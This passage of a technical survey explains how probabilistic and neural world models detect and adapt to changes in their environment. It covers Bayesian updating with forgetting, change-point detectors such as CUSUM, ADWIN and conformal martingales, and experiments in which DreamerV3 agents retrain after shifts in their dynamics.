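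The new interval still excludes the observed failure rate of 8%. It also does so after another 500 calls with 40 failures, when it runs from 4.7% to 7.0%. The widening is therefore a sign of a problem that appears before the interval includes the observed rate again. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) uses this sign, which takes little computation, to trigger a change detector, as the next section describes.

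Both strengths normally grow by N after each update, so an interval based on years of data would react as slowly as an old count. For changing environments, Suilen and colleagues cap the strengths. The cap acts like the memory in exponential discounting. A low cap makes the intervals adapt faster but settle more slowly when nothing changes.

They tested the method on a chain of 30 states in which the agent tries to reach the last state in as few steps as possible. One action moves the agent forward with probability 0.95 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.05. A second action reverses these probabilities, and a third moves the agent forward or back to the start with equal probability. The agent needs about 69 steps on average to reach the end if it always takes the first action, and about a billion if it always takes the third.

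After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 runs through the chain, the researchers swapped the probabilities so that the agent needed the opposite action. They compared the intervals with single estimates and with UCRL2, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also allows for uncertainty in its estimates. Only the linearly updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap, and they adapted faster with lower caps. The researchers had similarly capped the priors of the other two methods, so limited memory alone does not explain the difference.

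They left out a fourth method, PAC intervals, which contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence. That guarantee assumes independent samples from a fixed source, so it no longer applies when the source changes. The linearly updating intervals have no such guarantee even when the source is fixed. In the tests where the environment did not change, policies based on these intervals usually did at least as well as the model predicted. Policies based on single estimates were more likely to do worse than predicted.

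The agent also had to keep trying actions that looked bad, so it took its preferred action with probability 0.8 and otherwise picked another at random. An agent that never tries an action gets no new data about it, so no update rule can correct an outdated estimate for that action. Random exploration does little harm in a simulated chain, but it may be unacceptable for a robot near people or a program that handles payments.

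### Digital twins that learn from their assets

Engineers have recently applied online counting to digital twins, which are models of physical assets, such as bridges or engines, kept up to date with sensor data. In *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues, 2026), the asset is a simulation of a Swedish railway bridge. Each time a train crosses, neural networks use the bridge's vibrations to estimate where it is damaged and how badly. The twin then chooses whether to do nothing, allow only light trains, or make a minor or full repair.

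The twin distinguishes 37 states: one for an undamaged bridge and six levels of damage in each of six regions. A full table of transition probabilities for four actions would have 5,476 entries, far too many to learn from the 60 time steps in the bridge's simulated life. Varetti and colleagues therefore assume that the chance of damage worsening by zero, one or two levels does not depend on its current level, and they treat improvement after a minor repair the same way. They also assume that a full repair always returns the bridge to its undamaged state. This leaves nine probabilities to learn, three for each of the other three actions.

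In 100 simulated runs, the twin that updated these probabilities and recalculated its policy earned 17% more reward than one that kept its initial model. The bridge never reached the failure state with either twin, although the researchers report that it can with a fixed model whose initial probabilities are far enough from the truth. The updates barely changed the twin's accuracy in recognising the current damage (93.6% against 93.2%), so the gain came from better planning.

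Much of the gain probably came from learning about repairs. The initial model already matched the simulator closely on deterioration. With no action, for example, it gave a 48% chance of no further damage in a time step, compared with about 45% in the simulator. But it gave minor repairs a 41% chance of a two-level improvement, compared with about 75% in the simulator. The prior had the weight of only 22 observations, so a few repairs could shift it noticeably.

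The experiment tests whether a twin can correct a wrong initial model, but it provides less evidence about drift, because the simulator's deterioration rules stay essentially the same throughout each run. The twin never discards a count, so if the bridge began to deteriorate faster after decades of service, the twin would have the same problem as the model of the alarm service. Varetti and colleagues leave abrupt changes and time-dependent deterioration to future work, and suggest that these may require forgetting.

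### Learning from the results of the whole system

All these methods assume that the program can observe individual transitions. Often it has only records of how the whole system performed, such as the share of missions that succeeded. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, show how to infer the probabilities in a Markov chain from such records.

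One of their examples is a fruit-picking robot. The robot gets into position with probability 0.9 and tries to pick a fruit, which fails with probability f. After a failure, it starts again with probability r and otherwise gives up. The probability that it eventually picks the fruit is

P = 0.9(1 − f) / (1 − 0.9fr)

An 80% success rate in past missions would not be enough to determine f and r. A robot that fails 11% of its picks and never retries would have that rate, and so would one that fails 56% of its picks and always retries. The first would use 2 units of energy per fruit on average and the second 4.8, so a prediction of battery life based on the success rate alone could be badly wrong.

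Another measurement can determine both rates. If the average mission also took 4.75 seconds, the only solution is that the robot fails about 32% of its picks and retries after about 81% of failures. The model can then predict an energy use of about 2.8 units without anyone measuring it.

Real records are uncertain, so the method, called EPIK, searches for probability distributions over f and r whose consequences best match the records. In controlled tests with one unknown probability, its average estimates were within 0.004 of the true values. EPIK runs before the system starts, and its results can serve as priors for an estimator such as KAMI, which updates them using individual transitions.

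*Multi-Level Bayesian Calibration of a Multi-Component Dynamic System Model* (Kapusuzoglu, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2023) combines measurements of single components and of the whole system during operation, using gas turbine blades as its example. The component measurements update the parameters first, and the resulting posterior becomes the prior when the system measurements arrive. The measurements can be taken at different times, which is useful when inspectors examine different components on different days.

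### Why new parameters cannot repair missing structure

Every update described so far changes the numbers in a model but not its structure, so none of them can add a missing state.

The payment program from the first section retries once after a failed attempt. Suppose the payment service is down 2% of the time, and each outage lasts long enough that the retry fails too. Then first attempts and whole payments both fail with probability 0.02. In the program's model, attempts fail independently with the same probability q, so a payment fails with probability q². If the program estimates q from first attempts, q settles at 0.02, and the model predicts a payment failure rate of 0.0004, a fiftieth of the true rate. If it fits q to the rate of failed payments instead, q settles at about 0.14, and the model predicts about seven times as many failed first attempts as actually occur.

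Forgetting can hide this kind of error. When the memory is short, the estimate of q rises during each outage and falls afterwards. This may improve the predictions, because a recent failure makes another one more likely. But the moving estimate makes a constant pattern of outages look like a changing environment, just as a weekend surge in traffic looks like a change when the model leaves out the day of the week.

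The bridge twin has a similar weakness. If badly damaged concrete deteriorates faster than lightly damaged concrete, the twin learns an average of the two rates. It then overestimates the risk to a lightly damaged bridge and underestimates the risk to a badly damaged one.

Bayesian updating also can't discover a transition that the model gives zero probability, because multiplying zero by any factor derived from the data still gives zero. Suilen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that engineers know in advance which transitions are possible. Varetti and colleagues add a tiny positive probability to every transition, so that the calculation can continue after a supposedly impossible event. Neither approach can add a missing state to the model.

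Engineers can make some allowance for missing structure with a discrepancy term, as Kapusuzoglu and colleagues do:

true response = model's prediction + discrepancy

The discrepancy may depend on operating conditions, and the program learns it from data along with the parameters. For example, the learned discrepancy can correct a simulator that always predicts too low a temperature at high speed, even if no one knows which mechanism the simulator lacks. However, a change in a parameter and a change in the discrepancy can sometimes explain the same data equally well. The learned correction may also fail under conditions the data do not cover.

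A program can instead keep several models with different structures and use data to choose between them. Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra (2022) describe a rescue robot that has trouble reaching a victim. Engineers often give such a robot a single model in which poor sensing causes the trouble, so the robot adapts to poor sensing even when the cause is something else. In the paper's approach, the robot starts with several models and updates its belief in each. It keeps the best one, along with others that remain plausible.

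Such a comparison can be much faster than estimating a parameter precisely. In the payment example, the model with outages predicts that if the first attempt fails, a retry will fail too. The independent model, with q fitted to all attempts, gives the retry a probability of about 0.04 of failing, so each failed retry favours the outage model by a factor of about 25. After three failed retries the factor is more than 15,000, enough to outweigh initial odds of a thousand to one against outages. But the program can make this comparison only if an engineer has already included a model with outages.

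## How can an agent tell that its environment has changed?

A model that constantly forgets old observations can follow a change without detecting it, but its estimates are noisy even when nothing changes. An agent with a change detector can keep old observations while the environment is stable and discard them only when the detector signals a change.

Most detectors monitor the model's prediction errors. Before each observation, the model assigns a probability to each possible result. If the model is right, unlikely results occur about as often as it predicts. After a change, the pattern of errors usually shifts, although some changes leave no trace in the data, as a later section explains. A single surprising result is weak evidence of a change, so a detector has to accumulate evidence over many observations.

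Every detector trades speed against false alarms. Statisticians usually measure false alarms by the average run length, the average number of observations before the first alarm when nothing has changed. They measure speed by the detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm.

### CUSUM

The standard detector is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Suppose an alarm service fails in 4% of calls, and engineers want to know if the rate rises to 8%. Each call provides some evidence for one rate over the other, measured by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two rates give to the result:

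failure: ln(0.08 / 0.04) = +0.693

success: ln(0.92 / 0.96) = −0.043

The unit is the nat, the unit of information for natural logarithms. CUSUM adds up this evidence in a running sum W, which starts at zero and never falls below it:

new W = max(0, old W + evidence from the latest call)

The program raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

About 16 successes lower W as much as one failure raises it. At a failure rate of 4%, there are 24 successes for every failure, so W tends to fall back to zero. At 8%, there are only 11.5, so W rises by about 0.016 nats per call on average.

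The reset at zero prevents a long quiet period from delaying the alarm. Without it, the sum would fall to about −131 over 10,000 calls at the old rate. After the change, the sum would take 8,000 calls to climb back to zero.

A simple choice for the threshold b is the natural logarithm of the desired average run length. For one false alarm per 100,000 calls, b is ln(100,000), or about 11.5. W grows by 0.0163 nats per call after the change, so it reaches this threshold in roughly 700 calls.

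This choice is safe, but the alarm comes later than necessary. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, call the guarantee behind it "very conservative" for CUSUM and suggest finding the threshold by simulation instead. In this example, a threshold of 11.5 produces only about one false alarm per ten million calls. A threshold of about 7 is enough for one per 100,000, but it shortens the delay by only about 300 calls, to roughly 400.

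### The limit on detection speed

In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging detectors by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the worst possible history. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves W at zero just before the change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews the results that followed. Lorden showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, not only in the limit of rare false alarms.

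As false alarms become rare, the shortest possible delay approaches

ln(average run length) / (average evidence per observation after the change)

The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. This formula gave the figure of 700 calls above. It describes the limit of very rare false alarms, so when false alarms are not that rare, a well-tuned detector can have a shorter delay than the formula gives, as the delay of 400 calls shows.

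These results assume that the observations are independent, that the change is abrupt and lasting, and that the distributions before and after it are known but its timing is not.

Small changes take disproportionately long to detect because halving a small change leaves about a quarter of the evidence per observation. The table shows approximate delays for a service that used to fail in 4% of calls. The detector is set for the exact new failure rate and is allowed one false alarm per 100,000 calls.

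| New failure rate | Evidence per call | Delay from the formula | Delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.0163 nats | 700 calls | 400 calls |
| 6% | 0.0045 nats | 2,500 calls | 1,100 calls |
| 5% | 0.0012 nats | 9,500 calls | 3,100 calls |
| 4.2% | 0.00005 nats | 225,000 calls | 24,000 calls |

A rise to 4.2% is enough to violate the medical-assistance system's requirement, but even the best detector needs about 24,000 calls to find it. The formula is of little use in this row because it gives a delay longer than the average time between false alarms.

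Engineers rarely know the new rate. If they set CUSUM for 8%, W tends to rise only when the actual rate exceeds about 5.8%. After a rise to 5%, the alarm therefore sounds only after an unlucky run of failures. This takes about 6,000 calls on average, twice as long as with a detector set for 5%. Engineers can instead run the calculation for many possible new rates and use either the largest result or a weighted average. Xie and colleagues point out that these calculations generally have no simple update rule like CUSUM's, so programs often limit them to a window of recent observations.

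### Bayesian changepoint detection

A Bayesian detector starts with a prior belief about how often changes happen. The simplest version, due to Albert Shiryaev, assumes a small fixed chance of a change before each observation and calculates the probability that the change has already happened. In the example, each failure doubles the odds of a change and each success lowers them by about 4%. The program raises an alarm when the probability passes a threshold, such as 99%. According to Xie and colleagues, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay. The false-alarm probability and the average delay are both calculated on the assumption that the prior is right, and the program still needs to know the distribution of observations after the change.

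Ryan Adams and David MacKay removed that last requirement in a widely used method from 2007, *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. Their method gives a probability to each possible run length, the number of observations since the latest change. The program keeps separate counts for each run length and uses them to predict the next result. After each observation, it raises the probability of the run lengths whose counts predicted it well. It also moves a small share of the probability to a run length of zero, in case a change has just occurred.

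Suppose the alarm service has just had 40 failures in 500 calls. If the program had known that the new failure rate would be 8%, these calls would favour a change by a factor of about 3,500. If it had considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely beforehand, the factor would be only about 100. Each call adds an average of 0.0163 nats of evidence, so making up the difference would take about 200 more calls. A prior concentrated on plausible failure rates would reduce that number.

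The run lengths also help with updating the model, because they indicate how much of the old data still applies. A program can average its estimates over the run lengths instead of always using a fixed amount of past data. Its probabilities are reliable only if its assumptions about how often changes occur and how the data behave between changes are roughly right. If they are wrong, the method does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

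### Adaptive windows

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", in 2007. It keeps a window of past observations and, after each new one, tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. The method needs neither a prior nor a description of the new behaviour.

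Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse ADWIN with this threshold:

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n₁) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations in the two parts, and a smaller δ makes false alarms rarer. The threshold works for any independent observations between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution.

This generality makes detection slower. If the window holds 100,000 calls with a 4% failure rate, the rate rises to 8%, and δ is 1 in 100,000, the difference between the averages exceeds the threshold only after about 5,500 more calls. The threshold has to allow for data that vary as much as possible between 0 and 1, but the results of a service that rarely fails vary much less. A threshold based on the observed variance could be lower.

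Komiyama and colleagues found that the original proof of ADWIN's error rates wrongly treats the window size as fixed, when it depends on the data. They proved a guarantee about the accuracy of ADWIN's estimated average rather than its alarms. Over T observations with M abrupt changes, the total error grows no faster than about √(MT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds whatever the size of the changes, because a change too small for ADWIN to detect is also too small to distort the estimate much. For gradual change, the bound on the average error per observation scales with the cube root of the drift's speed, so it halves when the drift is eight times slower.

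ADWIN monitors only an average. If a service's response times become more erratic but their average stays the same, ADWIN may never shrink its window of response times. Engineers would also need to monitor another quantity, such as the squared difference between each response time and its prediction.

### Tests built on betting

Another family of detectors looks for change by placing a series of bets. The program starts with one unit of imaginary capital and bets that the next observation will look unusual. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the capital doesn't tend to grow and has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, however long the program runs. The program raises an alarm if the capital does reach 100.

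Conformal martingales apply this idea without needing to know the distribution before or after the change. The program ranks each new observation among all those so far, for instance by the size of its prediction error. If the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, every rank is equally likely, whatever that distribution is. The program can therefore bet on the ranks. It might, for example, multiply its capital by 1.2 if an error ranks in the top half and by 0.8 if it ranks in the bottom half.

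But the capital usually shrinks during a long stable period, because the program keeps betting on a change that does not come. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which uses these martingales to decide when a prediction model needs retraining, notes that recovering the lost capital may take a long time. A CUSUM without a reset has the same problem, and the usual solution is similar. The program compares its current capital with its lowest past value.

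Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, give an example in which the original method takes at least about 9% as long to detect a change as the stable period before it lasted. After a million stable observations, the delay would be at least about 90,000 observations. Comparing the capital with its past values does not always solve the problem. In another of their examples, the delay with this comparison grows with the square root of the average run length, although the best possible delay grows only with its logarithm.

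One betting-based method starts a new bet at every observation, so that losses from long before the change don't slow detection. It also learns from the data which features of an observation best reveal a change. As false alarms become rarer, the method's detection delay approaches the same limit as that of CUSUM, even though CUSUM must be given the distributions before and after the change. In a simulation with a simpler version of the method, restarting the bets made detection up to about 350 times faster when the change came latest.

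The theory requires enough data from before the change. After the change, new observations join the old ones in the ranking and gradually come to look normal. Vovk and colleagues call this "decay". They illustrate it with 1,000 coin tosses that land heads half the time, followed by 1,000 that land heads 60% of the time. The capital grows after the change, but more slowly as the new tosses accumulate. If a change comes very early, or the program misses it for long enough, the evidence may never be sufficient.

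Conformal methods can also raise an alarm when the environment is stable but its observations depend on each other. The payment service from earlier sections has outages, so its failures come in clusters. This violates the independence assumption even if the pattern of outages never changes. A program with a Markov chain can avoid part of the problem by testing the transitions from each state separately, since these are independent if the chain is right.

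E-detectors, introduced by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), do not need independent observations. The engineers describe a set of acceptable behaviours, such as those in which no call fails with probability above 4%, whatever happened on earlier calls. The program then chooses bets that are fair or unfavourable under every behaviour in the set. Here, it can double a bet after each failure and multiply it by 0.958 after each success.

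The program adds one unit of capital before each observation and raises an alarm when the total reaches, say, 100,000. The false-alarm guarantee follows almost directly. If the behaviour stays acceptable, the average capital at the time of the alarm can't exceed the average number of observations made by then. Since the capital at the alarm is at least 100,000, the average number of observations before a false alarm (the average run length) must also be at least 100,000.

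Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They defined the old behaviour as losing by at least one point per game on average and looked for an improvement to winning by more than one. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

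A detector can have a large average run length and still raise false alarms early, for example if it raises one immediately in half of all cases and otherwise runs for a very long time. The new method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also limits the chance of early false alarms. With an average run length of 100,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 observations is at most 1%. For cases where even one false alarm would do serious harm, they have a version that limits the chance of ever raising one. Its detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

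### Using a world model's prediction errors

A robot's world model predicts many quantities at once, so engineers must choose which errors to monitor. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) tested the simplest choice, the average error across all the quantities. They trained agents with DreamerV3, which learns a world model and a policy together. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running. At each step, it predicted the next 16 steps, and they later compared these predictions with what happened.

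In one simulation, gravity increased by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure fell repeatedly, and the error rose with each fall. In another, a robot arm was holding a ball in place. Tripling the gear ratio of its elbow joint, to imitate a fault, raised the average error from about 0.4 to about 1.0. Hitting a real quadcopter with a broomstick during flight also caused a clear peak in the error, although the error fluctuated more than in simulation even before the blow.

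Most of the changes tested raised the average error, but some were indistinguishable from noise. In many of those cases, at least one variable still deviated noticeably. Changes to the whole environment, such as stronger gravity, tended to cause small errors in many variables, while a local fault caused large errors in a few. With the faulty elbow, the clearest error was in the elbow's rotation speed, and the movement of the arm's base hardly differed from the prediction.

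The arm experiment also shows a problem with using one fixed threshold. The average error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball, before any fault. A threshold low enough to catch the fault at 1.0 would have caused a false alarm then. A better detector would compare each error with the usual error for that part of the task. The study shows that the errors contain useful information, but it does not measure false-alarm rates or detection delays.

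Monitoring variables separately also creates more chances for false alarms. With 20 separate CUSUM detectors, engineers can keep the overall false-alarm rate about the same by raising each threshold by ln(20), or about 3 nats. In the alarm-service example, this would add about 180 calls to the delay, which is small enough to accept if the average would hide the change altogether.

In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) also warn that a single error statistic can hide changes in individual outputs. They monitor the gradient of the prediction loss, which shows how each new observation would adjust the model's parameters. If the model fits its environment well, these adjustments roughly cancel out over time. After the environment changes, they tend to point in the same direction and can also indicate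 which part of the model is now wrong.

### Why an alarm does not show that a change matters

How quickly a detector finds a change has little to do with how important the change is. In the medical-assistance system, the requirement on failed alarms is not threatened if the analysis service's failure rate doubles from 0.15% to 0.3%, but a CUSUM detector set for this change would find it after about 5,000 calls to the service. The harmful rise in the alarm service's failure rate, from 4% to 4.2%, takes about 24,000 calls to find.

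After an alarm, the program has to work out how the change affects its task. It can calculate this directly if it has a formula for the requirement, but agents with neural world models seldom do. Domberg and Schildbach suggest giving more weight to the errors that matter most for safety. In a car, for example, an unexpected sideways movement is more dangerous than an unexpected change in speed, because the driver or controller can't correct it as directly.

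Error in the predicted reward is not a reliable sign of change either. When the quadcopter was hit, this error rose slightly in simulation and fell slightly in the real flight. The reward depended mainly on progress towards the next waypoint, so the blow's effect on it varied with the quadcopter's position.

### How gradual drift can escape detection

A detector needs a baseline to compare the agent's prediction errors against. If the agent is still learning, its errors shrink and a fixed baseline soon becomes outdated. Engineers can instead use the average error over a recent period. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) used such a moving baseline for a DreamerV3 agent so that only abrupt changes would trigger an alarm.

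The drawback is that the baseline also follows gradual drift. Suppose the alarm service's failure rate rises steadily by one percentage point every 10,000 calls, and the baseline is the failure rate over the last 2,000 calls. On average, the baseline is 1,000 calls behind, so it differs from the current rate by only 0.1 points. The baseline's random error is at least four times as large, so the failure rate can double from 4% to 8% over 40,000 calls without ever differing noticeably from the baseline.

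A detector can also miss drift without an explicit moving baseline. If the program keeps updating its model and measures prediction errors against the updated model, the updates remove much of the error before the detector can accumulate enough evidence to raise an alarm. This is harmless if the program also checks the updated model against its requirements. But if it runs that check only after an alarm, the system can drift out of its safe range unnoticed.

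Engineers can guard against this by keeping a frozen copy of the last model they checked and testing new observations against it too. In the example, a CUSUM that compares a fixed 4% with 8% would usually raise an alarm before the failure rate reached 5.5%, within about 15,000 calls of the start of the drift. Harmless drift will also trigger alarms, so engineers have to replace the frozen copy whenever they accept the new behaviour as normal.

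## After a change is detected, what should be relearned and what kept?

When a detector raises an alarm, at least some of what the agent has learned is out of date. A program that records how often each transition occurs can discount its old counts one state at a time. A neural world model is harder to correct, because all its predictions depend on the same weights. The agent can keep or discard its recorded experience, its model's weights and its policy, and the best choice depends on the change.

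### How old experience holds a world model back

DreamerV3 learns from a replay buffer, a store of past observations, actions and rewards. Domberg and Schildbach (2026) describe DreamerV3's parts in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. An encoder compresses each observation into an internal state. A transition model predicts the next internal state from the current one and the action, and other parts of the network predict observations and rewards from internal states. The agent trains its policy mostly on imagined runs that the world model generates, so errors in the model carry over into the policy.

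In the original Dreamer algorithm, the program draws recorded sequences from the buffer uniformly at random and updates first the world model, then the policy. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that the world model can learn from records produced by an older policy, because the environment's response to an action does not depend on the policy that chose it. However, those records are only accurate while the environment stays the same. After a change, the buffer contains two different outcomes for the same action in the same situation, and the model learns something in between. If the buffer holds 150,000 transitions from before the change, only one sixth of the training examples describe the new environment after 30,000 new transitions, and three eighths after 90,000.

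*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect with DreamerV2, the previous version. A simulated arm could move to either of two targets, worth 4 and 2. The researchers then lowered the first target's value to 1 and let the agent gather new experience only near that target. With a large buffer, the model predicted a value of about 2.5 for the first target, halfway between the old value and the new one. With a small buffer, in which new records soon replaced old ones, the model correctly predicted 1 but forgot the value of the second target, which was now the better choice. The agent failed to adapt in both cases.

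Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues had found the same dilemma in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) when they emptied the buffer at the moment of the change. A neural network tends to lose old predictions when its training data no longer include examples of them, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues propose deleting old records only near new ones. Their program first learns a measure of distance, in which two states are close if the agent can get from one to the other in few actions. When a neighbourhood is full, each new record replaces the oldest one there. On a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, this buffer held about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. Only the agent with the smaller buffer adapted to the change.

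The experiments covered only changes in reward. A change in the environment's dynamics could alter which states are close together, so the program would have to keep updating its measure of distance. Local deletion is also less suitable for a change that affects every state, such as stronger gravity, because it leaves outdated records in areas the agent has not yet revisited.

### Delete the data or restart the model?

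Yang studied changes of this global kind. A DreamerV3 agent learned to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, training for 150,000 frames until its performance levelled off. Yang then either doubled gravity, to imitate a heavy load, or halved the strength of the motors, to imitate wear. Starting from the same trained agent, Yang compared three responses:

- **Keep training:** The agent continues with its full buffer.
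- **Delete old data:** The program cuts the buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000. Most of these still come from before the change, but new ones replace them within about 10,000 frames. The agent keeps all its weights.
- **Restart the dynamics model:** The program resets the transition model and the parts that make predictions from internal states. The agent keeps its encoder and policy.

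The table gives the average return (total reward per episode) over three seeds, which are repeated runs with different random numbers.

| Change | Frames after the change | Keep training | Delete old data | Restart dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| | Whole period | 260 | 414 | 351 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
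| | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |
| | Whole period | 173 | 404 | 354 |

The agent that simply kept training did not recover from either change within 90,000 frames. Deleting old data gave the best average return in every period, but its lead over restarting was clear only in the first 30,000 frames, when it was ahead in all three seeds for both changes. Later the two were about equal; with weaker motors, for example, deletion led by 56, 23 and 2 points in the three seeds. Even the best later returns were only about half the roughly 900 the agent had earned before the change.

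In this comparison, the program responded at the exact frame of the change, which a real agent would not know. Yang tested the complete system, in which a CUSUM detector triggers the deletion, only for doubled gravity. Across the three seeds, the detector raised no false alarms before the change and detected it 200 to 1,000 frames afterward. The agent still recovered to the same level as with a known change time, because the delay was short compared with the 10,000 frames needed to replace the old data.

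Yang attributes the success of deletion to the encoder remaining valid, since stronger gravity alters how the body moves but not how observations correspond to states. However, the restarted agent also kept its encoder and still recovered more slowly, which suggests that the old transition model, although wrong, was a better starting point than random weights. The description of the experiment leaves unclear whether the restarted model also trained on the reduced buffer. If it still used the old data, that could also explain its slower recovery, because the two agents would have differed in both starting weights and training data.

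The experiment covers only abrupt changes in one walking task. All runs started from the same trained agent, so the three seeds show how much recovery varies but not how much the result depends on that agent's earlier training.

### The size of the change

When Yang increased gravity by only 50%, deleting the old data worked worse than keeping it, because much of it was still useful. The agent that kept its data and continued training returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the one that deleted its data levelled off at about 716.

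In this task, deleting data after the mild change lost about 184 points, and keeping it after gravity doubled lost about 203. Because these losses are similar, an agent that can't tell mild changes from severe ones, and expects both equally often, would gain little on average from always deleting.

Yang suggests using the detector's statistic to decide how much to delete. This may be difficult, because a CUSUM's running sum is often only slightly above its threshold when the alarm sounds, whatever the size of the change. How fast the sum rose would be more informative. The agent could also set the old records aside instead of erasing them, train one copy of the model with them and one without, and compare the copies on new observations. This would take more computation, but the agent could reverse a wrong decision.

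### When old conditions return

Stored experience is especially valuable if the environment switches between a few recurring conditions. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) presents MBCD, an algorithm that keeps a separate dynamics model, policy and store of experience for each condition. MBCD runs a CUSUM for each stored model to check whether that model fits recent observations better than the current one, and another to check whether the condition is new. If a stored model fits best, the agent switches to that model and its policy. If the condition is new, it creates a new dynamics model and starts with a copy of the latest policy.

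MBCD was tested on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that faced headwinds, faulty joints and new target speeds. When the robot met a condition for the first time, MBCD did about as well as the method of Janner and colleagues, which used one model and one policy throughout. When similar conditions returned, after about 160,000 steps, MBCD identified them within a few steps and performed almost optimally. The single model did worse because it had blended the different conditions and lost what it had learned about each. In a harder test after initial training, the conditions changed every 25 steps, and MBCD still earned nearly as much reward as an agent given immediate notice of every change and the best policy for each condition.

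A bank of models does not need a new one for every change. MBCD used the same model with and without the headwind, because the wind barely affected the robot's movement. But each new model needs a warm-up period before the detector can rely on it, so the method fails if new conditions keep arriving faster than it can learn them.

Banks of stored models are also less suited to conditions that vary continuously. A robot arm's load and joint friction can each take any value within a range, so the arm may rarely meet the same combination twice. One option is to store models for a few typical conditions and adjust their predictions to fit the current conditions.

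### Fast and slow corrections

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ε-WM*, present a world model that works in this way. It combines three trained networks whose weights stay fixed while the robot operates. After each observation, the program uses the prediction errors to adjust how much each network counts and to update two kinds of memory, which correct the predictions:

- The fast memory responds immediately but loses 20% of its content at every step, so half is gone after about three steps.
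- The slow memory builds up over several steps and does not decay.

A bump against a robot arm mainly affects the fast memory, and its effect soon disappears. If the arm picks up a heavy object, the errors continue and the slow memory builds up a lasting correction. The slow memory moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before it, but no farther than usual after a brief disturbance.

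Zhang and colleagues compared ε-WM with ten other models on five simulated datasets. Each model was given 64 steps and then predicted the next 40 (two seconds). On each dataset, ε-WM's error, averaged over several prediction lengths, was 16% to 34% lower than the best alternative's. Within four steps of a change, its error fell by 59%, compared with 49% for the best alternatives. The two memories helped at different points in the forecast. Removing the fast correction raised the error at the first predicted step by 5% to 61%, and removing the slow one raised the error at the fortieth by 10% to 38%.

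MBCD did poorly in this comparison. On the running robot with random joint failures, its prediction error was 0.245, compared with 0.195 for a plain network that did not adapt and 0.124 for ε-WM. The test did not measure the rewards earned by stored policies, which are MBCD's main advantage. In a small control test that used the same planner for every model, ε-WM's average return was 93.1 and the second-best model's was 79.3.

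These corrections are fast because the networks that calculate them have already trained on similar changes. ε-WM's lead over the best alternative fell from 16% to about 6% when changes in gravity, joint damping and body mass went outside the training range. In these tests, the program cleared both memories before each 64-step observation period. The slow memory lasts long enough for a prediction, but the tests do not show whether it could replace a bank of models or retraining over months of operation.

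### Retraining while the robot acts

If a change is unlike anything in training, the agent may have to retrain its model and policy on new experience. Domberg and Schildbach automated this retraining for DreamerV3. Their system starts retraining when the average error in predicted observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average. It keeps the existing weights but excludes all data from before the change. It stops retraining when the prediction errors, the reward and several internal training measures have settled.

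They tested it on two simulated robots and a real model car:

| Robot | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged figure | One random joint's gear ratio halved | Nearly the old reward in under 10,000 steps (2 minutes of simulated time) |
| Four-legged robot | Three motors in one leg limited to a third of their speed | Stable walking after about 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
| Model car | Move from simulation to a real track | Stable driving after about 10,000 steps (8 minutes), reward near the simulated level after about 40,000 |
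| Model car | Socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip | Slower but stable driving after about 10,000 steps |

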